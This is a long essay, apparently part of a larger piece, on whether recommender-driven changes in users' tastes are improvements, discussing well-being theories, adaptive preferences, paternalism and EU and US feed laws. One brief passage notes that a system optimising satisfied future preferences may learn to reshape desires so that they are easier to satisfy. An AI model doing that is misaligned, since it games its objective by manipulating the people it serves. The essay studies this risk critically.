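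The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without your actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophical paper on changes of desire, calls the pleasure the machine gives an extreme case of something common, pleasure based on a false belief. Dev may enjoy feeling that he understands the out-group, but if the posts misled him, he doesn't understand it.

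Objective list theories can most easily explain how Dev could be worse off. Critics find them elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid view, on which a good on the list benefits someone only if it also brings them pleasure or satisfies a desire. On this view, playing Ana jazz would not have benefited her if she had kept finding it dull. Dev could still be worse off if he would have enjoyed the friendships he will now never make.

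### Wants that are easier to satisfy

Recommender designers mostly rely on the desire theory. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) observe in *Like It or Not* that researchers usually justify recommenders as estimating what people prefer and giving it to them, but that most of this research lacks an explicit and coherent account of which preferences matter for welfare. This gap is hard to ignore when the recommender changes those preferences.

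In January, Ella, a fifth invented user, wanted to learn to repair motorbikes. Few people with viewing habits like hers watched repair videos, so the app stopped showing them to her and showed her short comedy clips instead. By June she had stopped thinking about motorbikes and was enjoying her evenings.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, uses a simple desire theory, in which well-being is the number of satisfied desires minus the number of frustrated ones. Suppose Ella wanted ten things from her free time in January and got four of them, for a score of 4 − 6 = −2. In June she wants three things, all comedy clips, and gets all three, for a score of +3. According to this theory, she is better off in June, even though fewer of her desires are satisfied.

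A system trained to satisfy people's future preferences may find this route by itself, as Carroll and colleagues warn.

*The Desire Machine* takes the idea to its limit with an imaginary machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that actually happens. You are never frustrated again, but you lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy. The experience machine instead simulates a world that fits your wants. Most desire theories seem to imply that you should use the desire machine.

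Judging a change by the person's earlier desires rules out the machine, but it also rules out growing up. If we judge by the later desires instead, each of two possible new desires may be better by its own standard, and the obvious way to choose between them is to pick the one that is easier to satisfy. Wanting to take up woodworking would then be better than wanting to go to Mars. By the same reasoning, the best desires are those that reality already satisfies, which again supports using the machine.

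One repair is to hold that people benefit when their existing desires are satisfied, but not when they are given new satisfied desires. Dietz calls this the *reactive* view, and the opposing view, that new satisfied desires also benefit people, the *proactive* view. The usual argument for the reactive view is Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with a strong desire for more, which you can always satisfy. Few people think the drug would do them any good. The philosopher Connie Rosati adds that what is good for someone should suit the person she already is. If hypnosis or indoctrination gives her new concerns, they don't fit her, and she has instead "been made to fit them".

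But the reactive view also implies that Ana gained nothing by coming to love jazz, and introducing a friend to a hobby she will love does seem to benefit her. Dietz raises a further problem. If someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, owning it then seems to be good for her. So the view has to count satisfying a new desire as a benefit once the desire exists, which makes it hard to explain why creating the desire was not a benefit too. A company could exploit this by admitting that giving Ben a taste for outrage did nothing for him, while claiming that he has benefited from every clip since then.

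Other repairs restrict which desires count. A theory that gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole can give more weight to Ben's preference not to be someone who watches these clips every night. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only attraction counts, some of Ben's midnight scrolling satisfies no relevant desire. Neither repair helps much with Ella, who likes her clips and no longer has plans that they interfere with.

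*The Desire Machine* also considers requiring that a change of desire make a person's desires more coherent. It objects that someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and that a cruel desire can cohere with other cruel desires, as Dev's contempt might. The paper instead proposes that a satisfied desire is worth more the more *fitting* it is, meaning the more its object deserves to be wanted. Suppose the four desires Ella satisfied in January each had a fittingness of 0.9, and the three she satisfied in June each had 0.2. Her satisfied desires would be worth a total of 3.6 in January and 0.6 in June.

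This gives the verdict many people would want, but someone has to supply the values 0.9 and 0.2. As the paper acknowledges, this approach gives up the idea that only a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them. The standard can differ between individuals, so motorbikes could be worth wanting for Ella but not for Ana.

### Adaptive preferences

Ella's case resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting their wants to a restricted set of options. The standard example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses it against utilitarians who judge a distribution of goods by how well it satisfies people's wants. On their view, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss to him, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he is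 sure he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for withholding them.

Elster thinks an adaptive preference is flawed because of how it forms. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in his account, the fox in the fable of the sour grapes adapts unconsciously to escape the discomfort of wanting what he can't get. Deliberately giving up a hopeless ambition is different and may be wise.

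Suppose Ella had uploaded her own repair videos, the app had shown them to almost nobody, and after a few months she had decided she never wanted an audience. That would be the fox's reaction to the grapes it couldn't reach. The company could not fairly answer a complaint about its ranking by saying that Ella doesn't mind. It could test her indifference by giving her videos a normal audience for a month. If she started filming again, the indifference probably came from the exclusion.

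In the original story, however, the app just stopped showing Ella repair videos. Unlike the fox, who could see the grapes, she had no painful reminder of what she was missing, so she had nothing to explain away. The *Well-Being* entry has a closer parallel, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. When offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of either life. He isn't deceiving himself, but he might have been happier as a gardener. A narrow feed is probably more likely to leave users unaware of the alternatives, like the monk, than to make them disparage what they can't have, like the fox. Elster's account doesn't cover cases like the monk's.

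Martha Nussbaum looks at the content of a preference. Her list of central human capabilities, the things people must be able to do or be, includes health, the use of imagination and thought, planning one's own life, relationships with others, and control over one's surroundings. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and notes that many people throughout history have preferred not to grant women many of the functions on her list.

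On this approach, Ella's contentment matters little if her feed has cut her off from training, work and people who share her interests. She can still watch comedy every night, because the list protects abilities without requiring anyone to use them. The list would give no grounds for objecting to a feed that narrowed her music from six genres to two.

Terlazzo (2014) criticizes Nussbaum in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* for relying on the concept of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it. Alison Jaggar thinks Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. That concern is more serious if a company with a billion users decides which abilities are central and whose contentment to discount.

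Calling a preference adaptive can also insult the person who has it. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts two families of theories. According to one, women who accept abuse are irrational or lack autonomy, while according to the other, acceptance can be a sound response to the alternatives a woman has.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without insulting the people who have them. She regards a preference as suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better ones. Having such a preference doesn't imply that the person can't think for herself. Those who want to help should find out her reasons and work out any change with her.

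If asked this way, Ella might say that no garage within fifty miles would train her and she got tired of watching other people work on engines. Her taste for comedy would then be a reasonable response to bad options, and the remedy would be a place on a training course. Or she might say that she had forgotten how much she liked engines. Most narrow feeds would not meet Khader's first condition anyway, because watching only comedy seldom threatens anyone's basic flourishing.

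### The charge of paternalism

Ella is an adult who likes what she watches, and she might resent a stranger using a checklist to judge whether she should. If the company then fills her feed with motorbikes for her own good, the charge of paternalism is serious.

Part of it rests on a confusion between judging a life and interfering in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a very elitist view of what is good for people and still think that nobody may interfere with their choices. A theorist can even count autonomy among the goods, so that steering Ella would make her worse off in one respect even if it worked. An assessor can therefore conclude that the change was bad for Ella without concluding that the company may reverse it.

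The usual reply to the charge is that a recommender cannot avoid shaping what people want. Kanwal and Tran call such influence "neither bad nor avoidable", and argue that any design makes some actions easier and others harder. A feed, for example, has to put something first. The comedy clips also shaped what Ella wanted, and nobody asked her about those. On this view, ignoring these effects leaves them to whatever formula the company already uses.

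That is a good argument for paying attention to the influence, but not for letting the company choose a direction for her. A history teacher can't help influencing her pupils' politics, but we still object if she tries to recruit them to her party. She can, however, notice that she always calls on the same three children, and stop. Similarly, a company that sees its ranking has removed a whole subject from Ella's feed can put some of it back and let her decide what to watch. We would object if it kept promoting repair videos until she enrolled on a course, unless she had asked for help.

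Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move anyone's preferences from a baseline, in any direction. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, and that intervention may be needed to protect people's agency. Some of these cases are uncontroversial, but in the others the company would be acting on a contested view of how people should live.

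### Whether the user can still come to want other things

A less demanding test is to look at what else Ella could still discover and come to want, without judging whether her present wants are good. Kanwal and Tran recommend something like this for a system when its estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, or when those preferences conflict or keep changing. The greater the uncertainty, the more the system should favour keeping the person's options open.

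They borrow a measure called *empowerment*, which researchers often define as the amount of information that someone's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose Ella can make four different searches. If each leads to a different kind of feed, the measure is 2 bits. If two lead to comedy and two to music, it is 1 bit. If all four lead to comedy, it is zero, no matter how many videos the app holds.

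That covers only her surroundings. Ella can still search for "motorbike repair", and the app will probably show her results, but she no longer thinks to do it. So Kanwal and Tran say that empowerment must also cover how a system affects beliefs and preferences. An assessor could add a few unfamiliar subjects to Ella's feed over several weeks and see whether she follows them up as often as similar people who had a more varied feed.

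Narrowing appears to be common. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommenders made people's consumption more alike over time and reduced the range of what they encountered, without making them more satisfied overall. Some of this narrowing may result from wrong estimates of what users like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how a platform's intervention can force a system to take in new data and correct those estimates. If the app's estimate of Ella's tastes was wrong in January, showing her a wider range of videos would have served even her existing tastes better.

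It is harder to say how much breadth is enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* notes that studies have found recommenders amplifying some genres and overlooking others, but don't establish what good curation would look like. An assessor also has to judge which options are worth having, not just count them. Fifty gambling channels would give Ella more options but probably make her life worse.

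A narrower taste isn't always a loss either. Suppose Ana used to listen to six genres and now listens only to jazz. But she can hear what the bass player is doing, she has started reading about Harlem in the 1920s, and she wants to learn the piano. She has more to discover than she had in January, and she would still go to a folk concert if a friend invited her. Specialising in this way is a gain, because learning an instrument means neglecting other things, and someone who keeps every option open may never get far with any of them.

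Specialising looks worse when the subject has little left to discover and the person has lost interest in everything else. By that standard, Ella's year looks more worrying than Ana's, although both now watch mainly one kind of video. Dev may watch a wide variety of clips, but his contempt still narrows his future, because he is unlikely to befriend people in the out-group or learn from them.

### Costs that fall on other people

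The people Dev despises have a complaint that doesn't depend on how his life is going. He is glad of the change, doesn't regret it, wants the attitudes he has and, in the careful version of the story, also approves of how he got them. He therefore passes every test that relies on his own approval, but those tests don't take into account the neighbors he despises.

False certainty can have the same effect. Suppose Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, becomes convinced that a local shop is a front for a criminal gang and organises a boycott. He feels more useful than ever, but the shopkeeper loses her business.

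Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. The rule covers only facts, not moral disagreement. It would flag Bob's feed before the boycott, and it would flag Dev's feed if the posts gave him a false idea of how the out-group usually behaves. But the careful Dev checked his facts, so the rule doesn't apply to him, and an assessor has to look directly at how he treats people.

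Harm of this kind can be large even when the change in each user is small, as it was in the polarisation experiments. Suppose 100,000 landlords each receive one application a year from a tenant in the out-group, and a feed makes each landlord one percentage point less likely to accept. There would be about a thousand more refusals a year. Hardly any of the landlords would notice a change in themselves, and a survey of their satisfaction would not detect the harm.

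Dev and the landlords are responsible for what they do, as the company might point out, but the refusals are still a result of the change, and someone deciding whether the change was desirable should count them. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition would say that virtue is part of a good life, so contempt is bad for Dev as well. That may be true, but the rejected tenants would have a complaint even if it weren't.

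Not every loss to other people counts against a change. Carla's sister, for example, misses watching sitcoms with her. A man who leaves his church may deeply sadden his parents. Someone who became an abolitionist in 1840 threatened the income of slave owners, who had no right to it. An assessor needs some view of what people are entitled to, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about that too. A loss counts most clearly against a change when people lose something nearly everyone agrees they should have, such as safety, a fair chance at a home, or a reputation free from false accusations.

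A company that stops promoting hostile posts to protect the out-group isn't being paternalistic toward Dev, because paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. The company may still be wrong about the harm or restrict speech too much.

### Children

Finn is twelve. His feed was mostly football in January and nearly all about building muscle by June. He says he likes it. An assessor would learn little by comparing him with his former self, because his preferences would have changed a great deal at his age anyway and he had no settled view of what he wanted to become.

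Children are a hard case for several theories. *The Desire Machine* points out that judging by earlier desires would mean we should never have given up the ones we had as children. Requiring desires to develop coherently doesn't help either, since an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. Dietz notes that the reactive view has trouble explaining why a newborn, who has no desires about the distant future, would benefit from a long and good life. Some philosophers have suggested that children need their own theory of well-being.

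There are also reasons to be more careful with children's feeds. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, so novelty, approval and short-term results matter more to them. Finn's clicks are therefore an even worse guide to his interests than Ben's clicks are to Ben's. Kanwal and Tran also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, which suggests that some early influences may last.

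Without a reliable earlier self, the assessor has to give more weight to the result. Breadth matters a good deal, since Finn has hardly tried anything yet. An obsession with chess would be just as narrow, but he would be learning something, he might join a club, and he could drop it next year without losing much. If the muscle videos have instead made him ashamed to go swimming with his friends, he has lost exercise, company and some chances to discover what he likes.

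The objection to deliberately influencing preferences is also weaker for children. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape desires through habit, and parents and schools still do this openly when they teach children to share. A video company has no such role, and its aims may differ from a parent's, which is one reason some legislatures have begun to restrict personalised feeds for minors. But the case for steering children weakens as they get older. Finn can already say whether the videos make him happy or anxious, and an adult should ask him again at fourteen and at sixteen, giving his answers more weight each time.

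## Who decides which changes are improvements

By the time Finn is eighteen, most people would say that what he watches is his own business, but other people will still make many of the decisions behind his feed. Engineers write the ranking formula, managers choose what it should maximise, and legislators limit what both may do. When these people and the user disagree about whether a change in the user's taste was good, it matters whose judgement counts.

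### The user

The case for letting users decide is strong. Ana has to live with her tastes, so if she is wrong about jazz, most of the harm falls on her. She also knows things about her evenings that no company records.

But users' own choices often conflict. Ben chooses outrage clips at midnight and cookery videos at noon. Many economists would treat one of these choices as a mistake and try to work out what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach *preference purification*. They object that it assumes there is a perfectly rational agent inside Ben, cut off from the world by a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

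In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Ben's midnight choices look similar, and again the inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice is right.

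Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If nothing determines how to weigh enjoyment against health, he has no reason to rank either food above the other, and he could take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. So Joe may have no hidden preference to discover. Similarly, even a perfectly rational Ana might love jazz after a spring of listening to jazz, and folk after a spring of listening to folk.

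Franklin and colleagues cite a related formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which shows that an observer can't learn both what someone prefers and how rational they are from their behaviour without normative assumptions. Anyone who purifies Ben's preferences from his viewing log must therefore assume something about what counts as a mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has surely made one. The tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone's taste, but there is no comparable standard for ranking jazz above pop.

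Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. He argues that this version needs no inner rational agent. It could explain what is wrong with Ben's evenings, since his scrolling conflicts with his wish to sleep, but it wouldn't by itself show which should give way. Dev's attitudes may fit together, so the same explanation might not apply to him.

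Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice they call *regularisation*. An economist whose model requires consistent preferences can adjust inconsistent data to fit it, without claiming to have found what the person really wants. Similarly, a video company's software may need a single estimate of Ben's taste, but the company needn't tell him that the estimate is his true self.

### Opportunity instead of preference

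Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunity each person has, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. By this standard, more opportunity is better, even if those preferences are inconsistent.

Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. You want a larger pension even though you don't know whether at eighty you will spend it on a cruise, on care or on stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger one without judging how you should live. Sugden uses the term *responsible agent* for someone who treats their future choices as their own, even if they wouldn't make them today.

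With this standard, an assessor doesn't have to decide whether Ana's later self is wiser than her earlier one. But it is little help in assessing ranking. Ella can still search for motorbike repair, so on a literal reading she has the same opportunities as before, even though she no longer thinks to use them. An assessor could object if the app deleted the videos or gave her no way to use another feed. The standard provides no basis for judging what the feed has done to her tastes, and Sugden might well reply that no outsider should judge that.

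The economist Christian Schubert objected in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that people sometimes want to restrict their future choices, so the responsible agent is a poor role model. He would ask instead whether people can try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replies that most shoppers would choose a well-stocked supermarket over a shop selling only exotic things they have never tried. That is a fair point about groceries, but someone opening a video app often hopes to find something new. Asking Schubert's question would at least identify what Ella lost.

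Sunstein defends a larger role for outside help. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. He accepts that this is paternalism, though only about means. When a nudge creates the preference that leads people to approve of it later, he would examine their welfare directly or look at what informed people select when they have to choose actively. He adds that asking people afterwards still rules out some nudges. For example, a cafeteria that steers a worker towards salad fails his test if she dislikes the salad.

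Sugden's reply to Sunstein discusses Thomas, the patient who would be happy with either decision about his operation. If Thomas agrees to it but then reads a website about the risks just before surgery, he may wish he had refused. His judgement of what makes him better off depends on the context, so nobody can use that judgement to decide which context he should choose in. Measuring welfare directly may not avoid this problem, since Infante and colleagues point out that people's reports of their own happiness also depend on what they are paying attention to. Dev might rate his life differently after an hour of hostile posts than after an hour of comedy.

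Sunstein and Sugden agree about people who recognise their own lack of self-control, but not about how common they are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, and 70% said yes. Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and began by telling them that many people believe they have one. He would prefer to count how many people use tools that restrict them, and mentions a British betting firm whose 2.7 million online users locked about 3,000 accounts a week with its "panic button". By that test, problems with feeds seem more common than he supposed. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people given a limit-setting tool used it to restrict themselves, although the surveys had guided them.

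Sugden also admits that his book does not consider preferences that spread by contagion. Adapting an example from two of the book's critics, he imagines a small town where a new hypermarket changes its customers' preferences, and the change then spreads to other residents. This is ordinary on a social platform, where Dev's replies help determine what his neighbours see. The user's authority is strongest over changes like Ana's, which affect hardly anyone else. It also covers Ben's request for help, but it gives Dev no right to decide what happens to the people he despises.

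### The platform

A platform knows more than anyone else about what its users watch, and it can quickly test a new ranking on many of them. It can also correct its mistakes faster than a legislature. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, note that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes rapidly.

A company that trains its recommender on clicks has chosen clicks as its standard for improvement, even if it says that it decides nothing and only gives people what they want. In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, the director can't avoid deciding by giving customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on how she arranges the food.

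Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the cafeteria director should arrange the food in the way she thinks best for her customers. But she could instead rotate the dishes, let customers vote on the display, or give each end of the counter to a different caterer.

Their director also means well, while a video company profits from attention. Suppose an hour of viewing earns the company 10 cents, and ten million people change as Ben did, each watching an extra half hour a day. The change earns the company $500,000 a day. Carla's change loses it money every evening she runs instead of watching. A company that judged these changes honestly would often have to rule against its own interests.

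Edelman and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone intending to harm users. A person's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Each measure contains less information about what the person wanted. A subscription service might have a weaker conflict of interest, since it needs customers to stay for years, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that current designs have difficulty with long-term outcomes.

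### Experts and designers

Independent experts have less to gain from Ben's lost sleep. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* is an example of what they might contribute, though its authors come not only from universities and non-profits but also from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They began with four existing lists of values and risks, including one from the BBC's user research, and added ideas from feminist ethics and from African philosophies that emphasise bonds among people. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with about a hundred member organisations, then surveyed roughly 40 people from its membership. These participants helped revise the list by rating how much each value mattered for a particular kind of recommender and discussing the values in small groups.

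The list focuses on values instead of harms because a designer who stops maximising engagement needs something else to maximise. Knowing that a news feed should avoid false stories isn't enough to decide which true ones to put first.

But a list of values doesn't settle conflicts between them. Suppose a system can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos are bad for people with eating disorders. The paper asks whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to hide videos the person has said they want. A doctor can explain the research and an engineer can estimate how often the inference is wrong, but neither has special knowledge of how much the person's own request should count.

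The roughly 40 people surveyed also had no mandate from users, and the paper doesn't claim they did. It says the aim was not to find universal values, and that designers should somehow consult everyone their choices affect, including people who don't use the system. Those people would include the out-group in Dev's feed.

Edelman and colleagues think designers also need a better way to record what people value. A ranking of options can't show whether someone puts career above family out of ambition or under social pressure. Economists can try to correct for this by asking what the person would want with full information, but they then need an outside view of what counts as full information. Written principles, like those developers give chatbots, can include reasons more easily, but Edelman and colleagues object that such principles don't specify what a value is and can be taken over by political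 slogans.

One proposal is to build *thick models of value*, which would record how a person's values support one another and why the person holds them. For example, someone might value honesty because it makes trust possible. An assistant using such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

Such models should also help distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues give the example of the rejection of slavery, which looks arbitrary in a record of only what people preferred before and after. Among the invented users, Carla's running fits her long-standing wish to be a runner, while Ben's clips conflict with his wish to treat strangers fairly.

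The proposal leaves considerable authority with whoever builds the model. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how sentences are formed without determining what people say. But they want to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and someone has to decide which is which. Ana might say that jazz is more than a taste because it has become part of how she appreciates beauty. Dev could describe his contempt as loyalty to his own people and give reasons for it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

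### The state

A legislature can bind every company at once, so a firm that stops promoting profitable outrage doesn't lose its users to a less scrupulous rival. It can also protect people who have never opened the app. Sunstein (2021) argues in *Voluntary Agreements* that there is reason to help people who lack information or have behavioural biases, possibly through mandates and bans. He counts adaptive preferences among the biases, so this argument might extend to someone like Ella.

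One objection is that governments have interests too. A government with the power to decide which new tastes are improvements could decide that an interest in its critics is not an improvement. In an earlier paper, Sunstein acknowledges the danger in judging people's preferences after someone has changed them. He recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother and would say, if asked, that the change was an improvement.

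Sugden would let the state correct mistakes that people admit to. Most of us know that we don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so we might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses prominent. He contrasts this with fuel-economy rules for cars, which Sunstein supports partly because he thinks buyers neglect running costs. Sugden thinks this kind of argument can't justify the rules if buyers don't agree that they neglect those costs.

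On this view, Ben could authorise a legal limit on recommendations after midnight, but Ella would have nothing to authorise because she doesn't believe she has made a mistake. When landlords turn tenants away after watching hostile posts, the tenants have a separate claim and can ask the state for protection whether or not the landlords admit to an error.

### The public

People may also judge feeds differently as citizens than as users. Sugden accepts that residents of a small town might vote to preserve its traditional shops and still shop at the hypermarket, and he doesn't claim that either preference has more authority. Someone who clicks on outrage-provoking posts every night might similarly vote for a platform that recommends fewer of them.

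The organisers of a citizens' panel consult people as citizens. They choose members by lot so that the panel roughly resembles the population, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. In late 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum of this kind, in which about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the topic and did not have to adopt the results.

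Panel members have no advertising revenue to protect, and they can consider Dev's neighbours as well as Dev. They can also change one another's minds. Edelman and colleagues point out that preference data would show one group ranking free speech above content moderation and another doing the reverse, as if the difference were just a matter of taste. In a discussion, each group can explain what it thinks free speech or moderation is for.

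However, majorities could end up shaping minorities' tastes. A random panel of 100 will have about two members from a group that makes up 2% of users, and a 13% chance of having none. Organisers can reserve seats for the group, but its members will still lose most votes. Suppose a panel asks for more "wholesome" recommendations, and most of its members think gay romances are unwholesome. A teenager who might have learned something about himself from a gay romance would then be less likely to come across one. The next panel will include people who have spent a year with the new feed, so its members may be even more inclined to think gay romances are unwholesome.

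One way to limit this risk is to ask panels only about harm to others and about methods of influence, such as exploiting tiredness, and leave the rest to users. A panel could then advise on the posts in Dev's feed but not on Ana's jazz. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because a majority that dislikes a taste can usually describe it as a danger to society.

### Choosing among rankers

A platform could let outside organisations rank its content and let each user choose among them, instead of picking one authority. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed this in 2020 and called it *middleware*. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have built. Ana could use a jazz magazine's ranker, and Carla could use a running club's. A minority could avoid the majority's idea of wholesome content by running its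 own ranker.

This arrangement suits Sugden's standard, since it expands people's opportunities without requiring anyone to say which taste is best. But he points out that a competitive market tends to supply both tools for self-restraint and ways to escape them. Ben could choose a ranker that hides outrage clips after eleven, then switch to another five minutes later. Sugden notes that self-restraint sometimes works only if the law prohibits certain voluntary transactions. A milder solution is to delay any switch before it takes effect, as in the screen-time experiment.

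Dev would probably choose a ranker that reflects his contempt for the out-group, so competition does little to help its members. Rankers funded by advertising would have the same conflict of interest as the platform. If most people never change the setting, whoever chooses the default keeps most of the power.

### What the law decides

The main laws on feeds regulate how a system influences people, what harm it causes, or whether someone agreed. None of them requires anyone to decide whether a change of taste is an improvement.

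| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Process and result together |
| EU Digital Services Act, rules on recommenders | An explanation of the ranking and, on the largest platforms, a feed without profiling | Consent |
| EU Digital Services Act, systemic risk | The largest platforms must assess and reduce serious harms | Result |
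| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | No deceptive interfaces, and a way to turn off addictive features | Process and consent |
| New York and California laws on minors' feeds | A parent's permission for a personalised feed | Consent, given by a parent |

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

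Ben's lawyer could argue that showing him outrage clips when he is tired impairs his decisions. She would then have to show that the lost sleep amounts to significant harm, though under one of the Act's recitals harm can accumulate over time. The ban would not apply to a system that used a deceptive technique to give someone a harmless taste.

The ban also concerns decisions, not the preferences behind them. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's *behaviour* and cause physical or psychological harm. The same four researchers criticised that draft in *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022). They wanted its account of manipulation to draw on research into preference change, and its account of harm to include wasted time and the loss of an unmanipulated opinion. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive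 techniques to subliminal ones, but it still doesn't mention preference change. By June, Dev may decide with a clear head each time he opens a hostile post, because the feed changed what he wants rather than how he decides.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Ben can therefore opt out of a feed that has learned when he is tired, but the alternative may not be calmer. A ranking by overall popularity involves no profiling and could still put posts that provoke outrage first.

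The same large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being and negative effects on civic debate and fundamental rights. This part of the law comes closest to covering what happened to Dev, because a regulator can consider people other than the user and doesn't need to find anyone who regrets the change. But the company assesses its own product first, and the European Commission then supervises it.

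The Commission has begun to treat addictive design as a risk of this kind. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would turn the EU's existing rules on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations for digital services. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position when it was proposed. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and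 colleagues (2026) welcome many of its ideas but question its scope, coherence and whether it would protect people effectively.

The proposal would ban interface designs that manipulate or pressure people into decisions. It would also restrict personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes the main concern as influence on purchases. It would address addictive design mostly by letting users turn features off. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that these would include endless scrolling and autoplay. Ben could turn off autoplay, but the app might still show him outrage clips first whenever he opened it.

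Several members of the European Parliament object to leaving the switch to users. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian social democrat, who says this puts all the responsibility on users when the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants feeds without personalised recommendations to be the default, and addictive features to start only after explicit consent. Users would still make the final decision under either approach, but given the evidence that people rarely change settings, the default would probably affect app use far more than the switch.

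In 2024, New York and California passed laws on what both call "addictive feeds". With some exceptions, they prohibit platforms from giving people under 18 a feed ranked using data about them unless a parent agrees. Finn's parents would therefore decide whether he gets a personalised feed, though nobody has to tell them how it might change his tastes. If they didn't agree, he could still follow the accounts that post muscle videos.

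NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block the law while the case continued, though it blocked a separate rule on displaying like counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority had treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts by its own standards as protected expression, but left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. That distinction gives companies a legal reason to say their rankings express their own judgement, which is hard to reconcile with telling users that the feed simply gives them what they want.

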